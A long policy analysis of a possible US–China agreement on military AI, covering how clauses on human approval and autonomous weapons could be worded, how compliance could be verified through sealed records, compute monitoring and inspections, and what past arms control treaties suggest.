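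A promise not to use AI in cyberattacks would be difficult to word. An attack by human hackers would be just as frightening, and nearly all serious cyber operations now use AI. Mentioning AI would therefore add little, and it would let an attacker excuse itself by claiming not to have used any. Deleting the word would make the promise stronger, but the text might then not count as an agreement on military AI.

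A clause against interfering with command networks would have to define "interfere". Neither government is going to promise to stop spying, so the clause would have to forbid disrupting or falsifying messages without forbidding intelligence gathering. But an intruder who can read messages in a network may also be able to block them, so the victim would have to guess the purpose of an intrusion.

Finally, as Sun notes, the same missiles, bombers and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. In a war over Taiwan, American forces might attack a satellite that guides Chinese anti-ship missiles and also cut off a nuclear unit. Including shared satellites in the promise would put valuable wartime targets off limits, but leaving them out would fail to address one of the most likely ways for a conventional war to become nuclear.

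### Two ideas of an autonomous weapon

Requirements for human approval and limits on weapons would both restrict how the two countries fight, so definitions matter more for these provisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The United States defines these weapons broadly and permits most of them, while China would ban them but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing.

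The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out the American rules. It counts a weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill on Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's website, defines the term in nearly the same words, so the definition may well outlast this administration.

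The directive does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) stresses that this does not require a human in the loop. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or request instructions. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt from the two rounds of senior review. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines.

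In its working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China (2022) lists five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon: lethality, full autonomy, no way to stop it, indiscriminate killing and learning beyond human expectations. A later paragraph proposes prohibiting weapons that have all five, although the paper introduces the list with "include but not limited to", which leaves some doubt about whether a weapon needs all of them. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, and *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, both interpret the definition as requiring all five.

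| | Directive 3000.09 | China's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binds the Pentagon | Proposal to other governments |
| Weapons covered | Any that select and attack targets after activation | Two groups, "unacceptable" and "acceptable" |
| Outright ban | None | Weapons with all five characteristics |
| Other autonomous weapons | Design rules, testing and, for many, senior review | Regulation, without detailed rules |
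| Drone that hunts landing craft for two hours and has an off switch | Autonomous, but allowed after review | Not "unacceptable", because an operator can stop it |

The two texts overlap on weapons that nobody could stop and that would kill regardless of the target. Such weapons would fail the directive's requirements, and the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The two governments could therefore sign a ban on the weapons China calls "unacceptable" without cancelling any weapons programs. A forecaster would have to count that ban as a signed agreement on the military use of AI.

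Chinese diplomats reject the charge that their definition is narrow. Those interviewed for *China's position on autonomous weapons* thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in the United States. They may be right about the oversight, but an army can still give such a weapon an off switch, which exempts it from China's ban. Reaching Critical Will contrasts China's package with other countries' proposals to outlaw any lethal weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A weapon would fall under that ban much more easily than under China's.

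According to the Lieber Institute, China would allow any other autonomous weapon as long as it had "appropriate" human involvement. The directive also uses the word "appropriate", and neither government has said how much involvement that requires. Leaving the word undefined would help diplomats agree on a text quickly.

The American position may also be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that Trump's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned in March that Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment. That is probably an overstatement, because the Congressional Research Service still described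 the requirement as in force in April, and a strategy memorandum does not by itself rewrite a directive. Still, American negotiators would be defending rules that their own government might change before an agreement was signed.

### Drafting a clause on human approval

After the Shenzhen meeting Treasury Secretary Bessent said that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Suppose that negotiators turn this into a sentence:

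*Neither Party's armed forces shall begin a major military action that uses artificial intelligence without the approval of a human commander.*

China could easily sign this provision because the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to keep major decisions in human hands. How much it would constrain the Pentagon depends on the wording of a few terms, as four hypothetical cases show.

In the first scenario, the American commander on Guam puts the island's defences into automatic mode an hour before China fires 1,000 missiles and drones at it. Writing for Brookings, Michael O'Hanlon argues that coordinating interceptors against a very large salvo would probably be beyond human battle managers, so the software has to choose what to shoot. Whether a human approved the action depends on what "begin" means. If the action began when the commander switched on automatic mode, a human approved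 it. If every interceptor launch is a separate major action, the software began hundreds of them without approval, but no military would accept that reading.

Negotiators would probably add an exception to the rule. An exception for "defence" would make the rule useless, because both governments would call a war over Taiwan defensive. An exception for shooting at missiles and drones in flight would be safer, though air defences can still misidentify aircraft. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

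The second case is a swarm of 300 drones with orders to destroy any landing craft in a stretch of the Taiwan Strait. A commander approves the launch, Chinese jamming cuts the links to the swarm, and the software picks every target. The swarm complies with the clause under either reading of "action". If the whole swarm is one action, the commander has already approved it, and if each strike is a separate action, none is "major", so none needs approval. The clause would prohibit this use only if it required approval of every attack, which is the rule the Pentagon is most likely to refuse.

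The third case is a cyberattack in which an AI agent breaks into the power company that supplies a naval base, waits three months and cuts the electricity as ships are loading. If an intelligence agency ran the operation, the words "armed forces" exclude it. If the military ran it, the result depends on whether it counts as "military action", and lawyers disagree about whether a power cut without physical damage is a use of force. Borrowing Sisson's phrase "intentional disruption of function" would settle that point and distinguish the power cut from the earlier spying. But it would also cover jamming a radar, which the drafters might not want to restrict.

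In the last case, software proposes 1,000 targets, a general signs the list at midnight, and crewed aircraft and missile units carry out the strikes. The clause requires "approval", and the signature satisfies it even if the general read only the first page.

CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. A House subcommittee has drafted language on AI used for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either approach would make it clear that the rules cover a target list, but the rules would still have to specify what the general must do before signing the list. Requiring a minimum review could be practical, since twenty officers who spent five minutes on each target would finish the list in a little over four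 hours. There is time for that before a planned strike but not during a missile attack, so "approval" cannot mean the same thing in both cases.

| Case | Words that decide | The clause is satisfied if | The clause is broken if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | "begin" | The action starts when a commander switches on automatic mode | Each interceptor launch is a separate major action |
| Drone swarm | "major", "action" | The swarm is one approved action, or each strike is too small to count | Each strike is a major action |
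| Cyberattack | "armed forces", "military action" | An intelligence agency acts, or a power cut is not military action | The military cuts the power without a commander's approval |
| Target list | "approval" | A signature is enough | The commander must examine each target |

A second draft could drop "major" and say what the commander has to approve:

*Before its armed forces launch an attack in which software selects or proposes the targets, a commander shall approve the type of target, the area and the period of the attack, except against missiles and drones in flight.*

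The clause would require the swarm to stop when its time ran out or when it left its area. The Pentagon might accept this, because jammed drones could still fight within those limits and the existing directive already requires something similar. China would be taking on a more specific duty than any in its published positions. The new draft does little to restrict the target list, because a general could approve "military vehicles" in one province without reviewing the targets in more detail. It also leaves the cyber case unresolved because it doesn't define "attack". More text could fix both problems, but each addition would give the two militaries something else to object to.

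### Limits on classes of weapons

A ban would go furthest, because it would prohibit some weapons even if a commander wanted to approve their use. The 2022 paper suggests following the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which governments adopted in 1995, before armies relied on such lasers. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban now. Vincent reports that the Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, and that its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems at scale. A broad ban signed in 2028 could outlaw much of what the command had just bought.

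Congress would probably resist too. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a framework that stresses human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Beijing would also have reasons to refuse. Chinese factories make most of the world's small drones, so a war fought with cheap machines would suit China's industry, and large swarms could help China exhaust Taiwan's air defences.

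A narrower ban could cover only autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged such a ban since 2021. The ban would leave American plans for the strait largely intact, because they rely on sinking ships. It would restrict both sides more in fighting on land, where either might want drones that hunt infantry. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a drone that attacks a truck also kills the soldiers inside. Sun has called more generally for the two countries to agree on categories of military AI that are strictly off limits, hoping these will become taboo.

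Any such ban faces a problem Kahl calls double distinguishability. Civilian and military networks use much of the same software, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Beijing might also prefer to negotiate elsewhere. China's *Working paper* (2025) supports the UN convention on conventional weapons as the forum for autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations there were still sharply divided in March 2026.

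Horowitz and Scharre's idea of off-limits areas avoids some of these problems because it restricts where a craft may go rather than how it chooses targets. For instance, the two governments could keep all armed uncrewed vessels a fixed distance from the bases of each other's nuclear missile submarines, and nobody would have to inspect the vessels' software. But both navies would lose a useful place to lie in wait for submarines, and China would probably ask for a much larger area than the United States would accept.

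## How compliance could be checked

Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles or warships, but counting a navy's armed drones would not show whether a person controls their attacks. Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that the same weapon can be remote-controlled or autonomous, depending only on its software. According to an article on the legal website Lawfare, lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that an operator normally controls. A navy could show an inspector that the setting was off, then switch it on after the inspector left.

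Access to a system's software would not be enough to establish compliance either. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is no accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether a system is a fully autonomous weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings that distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are learning to trace how neural networks reach their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

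### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power at lower cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such deals are rare because of the inspections they require. A government could settle its rival's fear of cheating by letting it inspect anything, but the rival would also learn how to win a war against that government.

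In their model, one state can arm in secret while another tries to detect it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can offer part of that saving as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the model's discount for future payoffs, the first state can be kept honest when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, W is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than after a failed deal, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

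Suppose λ is 20 percent, S is 5, W is 20 and k is 1. The right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 4τ, so the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent. If the weapon takes longer to build and λ is only 10 percent, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough. The time needed to build a weapon therefore matters a great deal. A navy could change the software on its drones overnight, while a battleship takes years to build.

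Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection a deal needs the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies can meet it, the two sides can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the inspected state cooperates. An open deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that the access must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An open deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements. If Washington needed a 50 percent chance of detecting Chinese cheating, but any access that gave it more than a 40 percent chance would also show it how to disable China's coastal defences, there would be no deal.

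Inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. A Chinese refusal to open a drone base would likewise be only weak evidence of cheating.

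Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to pose a greater security risk to closed societies, where inspectors would learn more that was not already public, and at military-run sites. The same inspection would therefore be riskier for China than for the United States. A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether each side complied, provided that both governments trusted it to be honest and to keep spies out.

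The theory fits the three periods studied, which together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. But three cases are few, and other explanations for the failed negotiations, such as domestic politics, are hard to rule out. The model's main lesson for military AI, which does not depend on these cases, is that better sensors make an agreement easier only if they expose cheating faster than they expose other secrets.

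### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examine how two features of a technology affect this trade-off. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and closer inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

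The authors applied both variables to 24 weapons technologies. The table shows examples from their study.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s on | Warships, artillery, combat aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material | Cyber weapons, satellites, recent drones |

Prospects for arms control are best in the top left and worst in the bottom right, called the "dead zone". Governments failed to agree on limits for almost every technology there. In 1984, for example, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems.

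Compliance with limits on military AI would be hard to check for two reasons. The same kind of model can guide a delivery drone or an attack drone, and any sign of its purpose may be deep in the code. AI is also spreading into so many weapons and products that inspecting one system could expose the weaknesses of others. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI itself face "insurmountable challenges".

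That conclusion is too broad for some of the agreements the two governments might sign. The study measures how easily observers can tell civilian technology from military technology, but checking a rule on human control requires them to tell one military use from another. That is even harder with armed drones, because the autonomous and remote-controlled versions can be identical. A nuclear launch system has one use and no civilian version, so it does not belong in the dead zone. But it holds some of a country's most valuable secrets, so a technology with few uses isn't always safe to show to a rival.

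A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), is a little more hopeful than its authors' earlier work. It still rejects an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear inspectors can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's other forces, which would be harder for AI inspectors. But it argues that governments could make military AI easier to recognise by running it on distinct hardware or isolated networks, or by adding a verifiable "watermark" that civilian systems lack. It cites rockets as a precedent. Long-range missiles and space launchers looked alike in the early 1960s, until the superpowers moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them.

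The Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction by rushing to adopt commercial models. A watermark would also identify only the systems whose owners chose to mark them. It would help two willing governments reassure each other but would not stop either from cheating.

### Satellites, declarations and tests

Satellites and spies can gather evidence without the other country's consent. They can count uncrewed boats in a harbour, follow them at sea and watch exercises. Listening stations may also detect the radio link between a drone and its operator, but this is poor evidence of whether a person is controlling the drone, because a drone that is not transmitting might be waiting for an order, and one that is sending video to its operator might still be choosing its own targets. An engineer who defected could reveal more, but no government can rely on that happening.

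Improving these tools can even make an agreement harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI analysis help states observe compliance, but that the same information can give them a military advantage. For example, daily images of every drone base on the Chinese coast would help the United States plan to bomb the bases as much as they would help it check a limit on drones.

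In a data exchange, each military would tell the other what systems it has and how it uses them. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who work on arms control for robotic weapons, describes a scheme in which governments would declare the autonomous weapons they already own. A declaration isn't proof, but the other side could try to check it. If China declared 200 armed boats and satellites found 300, American officials could ask about the difference. But satellites could not confirm or contradict a declaration that all the boats needed human approval to fire.

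Declarations can also reveal more than the sender intends. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that governments must consider what a rival might infer from stored data with future analytical tools. A list of software faults that looked harmless in 2027 might let a rival with a better AI model work out in 2032 how to confuse the whole fleet. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept.

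Observed tests would produce stronger evidence. Chinese officers could watch an American crew cut the link to an armed boat and see whether it held its fire. The test would show only how that boat behaved in those conditions with that version of its software, and it would reveal some of the boat's weaknesses.

Inspectors could look inside the boat instead. CSET's *AI Verification* (2021) proposes "verification zone" inspections of a limited part of a system's software, to see whether any AI in it could control a function that the agreement regulates. On the boat, inspectors might check only the controls that fire the gun. If the gun could fire only after a signal from a separate, simple circuit that a person operated, they might not need to see how the boat finds its targets. But a mechanic could bypass the circuit after the visit, so inspectors would need seals, repeat visits or both.

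Joint tests could begin before any agreement. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades trying out monitoring methods that later became part of the treaty's verification system. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Testing the trigger circuit on an obsolete boat would be a low-risk way to start, because neither navy would have to show the other anything it still relied on.

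### Sealed records of human approval

The most developed idea for autonomous weapons is to check how armed forces use them rather than what the weapons can do. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that weapons keep records of how people controlled them, and that a treaty organisation help confirm that a given record belonged to a particular weapon and use of force. Altmann still favours secure records, partly because he thinks reading the weapon's software would be too intrusive.

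A version for two countries could work as follows:

1. When a drone attacks, it stores what the operator saw, the order to attack, and the time.
2. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. The military sends the hash to the other side or to a neutral body and keeps the record secret.
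4. If the two sides later dispute an attack, the military hands over that one record. Inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they already have.

The military could not rewrite the record after a scandal, and it would not have to disclose anything about attacks that nobody questioned. The number of hashes alone could reveal how often a force was firing, but the military could hide this by sending hashes at fixed intervals, most of them for empty records.

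Inspectors could also check records at random. Live attacks are rare in peacetime, so the records would mostly come from exercises. If 5 percent of the records lacked a human order, an inspector who opened 20 at random would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one such record.

The records would leave serious gaps in verification. An operator could approve 50 targets in a minute without looking at them, and each record would still contain a valid order. If the agreement set a minimum time for each approval, the recorded times would reveal approvals that were too fast. A dishonest military could also have software issue orders in an operator's name, or build drones that kept no records.

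The main weakness of sealed records is that compliance in peacetime does not guarantee compliance in war. A navy could require human approval in every exercise for ten years, then drop the requirement on the first night of an invasion, when the two sides would no longer be exchanging hashes of their records. Sealed records therefore suit a rule about peacetime encounters at sea much better than a wartime limit on drone swarms.

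### Monitoring computing hardware

Most verification research in 2025 and 2026 deals with the chips used to train and run large AI models rather than with weapons. Big data centres are easier to find than software because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power and cooling. An agreement could require each side to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with chip inventories, power use and records from the machines.

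*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre inspections as feasible today, though they need many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a finding that the strictest auditing, which includes short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips, and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to fill part of this gap with a gateway device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster of chips for later checks. With this device, the two sides might not need to agree on a processor that both trust, which matters when one country designs most of the chips and the other suspects them of containing back doors.

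Verification would have to work against a state with a large budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on evading detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers only specialised AI chips, and leaves open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which might be the hardest obstacles to admitting Chinese inspectors to a data centre in Virginia.

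Daley examines a US–China agreement of this kind and finds that monitoring would reveal how quickly each country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites supported national security work. Researchers have shown how to reduce such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a whole system facing a hostile state. The threshold would also become outdated, because more efficient training would let a permitted run produce a more capable model, and some models now give better answers when they compute for longer, without any new training.

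The larger problem for military AI is that computing power is often the wrong thing to measure. Drones can run on small models, which a modest cluster could train. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to monitor only the computing used for military AI development. But both armed forces draw heavily on civilian technology, so much of the relevant training would take place in company data centres without being labelled as military. Monitoring chips would be a sensible way to check a limit on frontier models, but it could not confirm that a person had approved an attack.

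### Inquiry after an incident

Because AI is hard to inspect, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing what states do with it rather than what they possess. The evidence would then be the effects of an action, such as a sunken boat or a jammed radar. They acknowledge the disadvantage that states can respond only after the damage is done.

After a collision between two uncrewed boats, each navy could hand over its boat's track data, its messages to the boat and any sealed records from that hour. Investigators could compare the two sets with each other and with radar data from passing ships. Agreeing beforehand on which data to save would help a great deal, because a government deciding during a crisis might prefer to keep everything secret.

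An inquiry might establish that a boat fired without an order, but not whether the government that owned it had intended this. A government caught with an autonomous weapon could blame a software fault, sometimes truthfully. An agreement could avoid this problem by making each side responsible for what its craft do, whatever the cause. The inquiry would then need to establish only whose boat fired and whether a person had ordered it to.

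### How much detection is enough

Most of the possible provisions differ in how much access a check would require.

| Provision | What could reveal a breach | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft stay out of an agreed area | Radar and satellites | None |
| Advance notice of swarm exercises | An exercise that nobody announced | None |
| Human approval before uncrewed craft fire in peacetime | Sealed record of the disputed shot | One record at a time |
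| Wartime limit on drones that choose their own targets | Software on the drones before a war | Repeated inspection of many weapons |
| Human decision on nuclear launch | Launch procedures and equipment | Some of the most secret sites in the country |

The two governments could make what Coe and Vaynman call closed deals on the top two provisions. For the others, the amount of monitoring needed depends on how tempting it would be to cheat.

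A simpler calculation than theirs gives a rough minimum. Let *G* be what a government gains if it cheats without detection, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *p* the chance of being caught. If compliance is worth zero, cheating is worth

(1 − p)G − pL

on average. Compliance is at least as good when this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G ÷ (G + L)

If a rational rival would gain 2 from an undetected violation and lose 6 from a detected one, a government could deter it with a detection rate of at least 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percent.

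| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 6 | 2 | 75% |

Several weak methods might be enough when combined. If intelligence, data exchanges and random checks of records each had a 10 percent chance of exposing the same violation, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government able to evade one method would try to evade the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, stresses that researchers still know little about how to combine methods so that they make up for each other's weaknesses instead of adding new ones.

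False alarms raise the minimum, because a government that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. If an honest government has a probability *f* of being wrongly accused and punished, the condition becomes

p ≥ (G + fL) ÷ (G + L)

A 10 percent chance of a false accusation raises the 25 percent to 32.5 percent. False alarms could be common with military AI because a software fault can look just like a deliberate violation.

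Detection also has to lead to a response. Dodge and Hochberg, who consider meaningful verification of AI almost impossible against a hostile regime, note that other countries knew Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to act. If Washington would punish only half of the violations it detected, it would have to detect 50 percent of them rather than 25. If it would punish fewer than a quarter, even perfect monitoring would not be enough. A lack of will to punish violations is a stronger objection to an agreement than the difficulty of inspecting software, because no technology can fix it.

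Timing matters for the same reason, so the relevant figure is the chance of detecting cheating before it pays off. Daley observes that a monitoring system provides information but no warning if it detects a banned training run only after someone has copied the finished model. A change to drone software on the eve of an invasion would leave even less time, since the gain could arrive within hours, and the chance of detecting it before then may be close to zero.

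Governments set verification standards by political judgement rather than by formula. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check a full ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, and Daley points out that both numbers reflected political judgements about acceptable risk. Opponents of an AI agreement could keep describing new ways to cheat and demand closer inspections each time. The inspections would then look more like spying, and the other side would refuse them, which would increase suspicion. Agreeing in advance on how large a violation the verification system must detect, and how soon, would make it harder to keep raising the standard.

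### Promises that may need little checking

Some promises may be worth keeping even if nobody can check compliance. The usual example is human control of nuclear use. No president or party leader wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake, and handing the decision to software would also mean giving up personal power. If secret cheating brings no gain, *G* is zero or negative, and the formula requires no detection.

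Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out states that would not arm even without a deal, because there would then be "no need for any deal". By that reasoning, the Lima pledge was unnecessary, since it required little change from either government.

Each side's suspicion of the other could by itself make a false alarm more dangerous, and a promise can reduce that suspicion a little. A promise also gives officers and engineers in each government a reason to object if somebody proposes to automate another step.

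However, the shared interest could weaken, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, Perimeter, although most accounts say it left the final step to officers in a bunker. China, with its smaller arsenal, might also want one if American surveillance improved. *G* would then be positive. Exposure would lead the other side to put its own missiles on higher alert. If the resulting loss were 20 and *G* were 1, the chance of detection would need to be about 5 percent. Spies might provide that, though neither government could be sure.

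A system that retaliates automatically deters an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a government that built one for deterrence would have to reveal that it had broken its promise. A government that only wanted to be certain of retaliating would not have that reason to reveal the system, so its violation would be the hardest to find.

According to an article on arms control in War on the Rocks, mutual interests can be insufficient because an agreement also has to balance transparency against secrecy. The nuclear promise can probably work without inspections as long as it covers only the final decision. Self-interest would be a much less reliable safeguard for a promise about the software that advises the person making that decision. Both militaries have good reasons to want faster warnings and better recommendations, and they could come to depend on them without deciding to break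 an agreement.

Inspectors would not notice that kind of change by looking at the launch equipment. A better check might be for each side to describe, once a year, the points at which a person must act and the kinds of information that person receives without AI. The descriptions could omit locations, codes and technical details. They could be false, but each government would have to ask its own officers for this information before it could answer.

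## What past arms control agreements show

Governments have often signed arms control agreements they had no way to check. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, analysed 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent provide no oversight, not even a forum for raising concerns. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. A short US–China text without inspections would therefore not be unusual. The best evidence on whether it would restrain either country comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, nuclear rivals that also expected each other to cheat.

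### Seven agreements

The 1963 hotline linked Washington and Moscow, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Incidents at Sea Agreement set rules for encounters between the American and Soviet navies. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers, while the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire type of weapon worldwide. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

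| Agreement | Trigger | First proposal to signature | Monitoring | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Fear of accidental war, then the Cuban missile crisis | April 1962 to June 1963 (14 months) | None | Still in use after several upgrades |
| Partial Test Ban | Radioactive fallout, then the Cuban missile crisis | May 1955 to August 1963 (8 years) | Each side's own sensors | In force |
| Incidents at Sea | Collisions and near misses between the navies | 1968 to May 1972 (4 years) | Yearly meeting of the navies | In force |
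| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Growing missile forces and new missile defences | January 1967 to May 1972 (5 years) | Satellites and other intelligence | SALT I expired in 1977; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Doubts about the weapons' military value | 1968 to April 1972 (4 years) | None, only complaints to the UN Security Council | In force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
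| INF Treaty | New Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and American plans to match them | November 1981 to December 1987 (6 years) | On-site inspections until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 after Russian violations |
| New START | Approaching expiry of the 1991 START treaty | April 2009 to April 2010 (1 year) | On-site inspections and data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. For example, the United States had already suggested a freeze on missile numbers in 1964, so SALT I could count as an eight-year effort.

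The United States asked for better communications with the Soviet Union in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar request in July, before the Cuban missile crisis that October. Each request was part of a plan for general disarmament, according to the official American history that accompanies the hotline's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). In December 1962, the United States suggested adopting the communications measures separately, and negotiators finished the hotline agreement six months later. They specified who would supply the teleprinters and a year's worth of spare parts, but did not define an emergency because the Americans thought it unnecessary to list every situation in advance. In the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the United States used the line to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. The US–China plan for an AI incident channel also leaves its key term undefined,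 but the hotline's history suggests that the plan's lack of named offices and equipment matters more.

The test ban took much longer because the two sides disagreed about inspections. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces the ban to a Soviet disarmament plan of May 1955, which also demanded the closure of all foreign military bases. The United States later insisted on inspectors, whom the Soviet Union regarded as spies. American military leaders worried about increasingly unlikely forms of cheating, including tests behind the moon. The talks collapsed in 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

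In September 1961, the American and British leaders offered to ban only nuclear tests in the atmosphere, a technical solution that needed no inspectors. The Soviet Union had just resumed such tests and refused. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted almost the same idea, with tests in space and under water added to the ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days, nearly two years after the original offer.

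The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with a more routine danger, unsafe encounters between American and Soviet warships. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks the following year, the Soviet Union agreed in 1970, and the heads of the two navies signed in 1972. The agreement forbids mock attacks and requires ships that shadow others to keep clear of them, but it does not limit weapons or set a minimum distance. It needs no inspectors because a captain can see whether another ship is aiming its guns.

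The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to verify compliance with SALT I and the ABM Treaty. Missile silos and large radars take a long time to build and are visible from orbit, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

Biological weapons are much easier to hide. President Richard Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed while building a large secret programme that continued into the 1990s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022).

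*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examined three types of nuclear agreement and found no known major failures in the strongest widely used verification system for each, although weaker earlier systems had failed. But good verification can't by itself keep a treaty in force. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no negotiations on a successor were under way by December.

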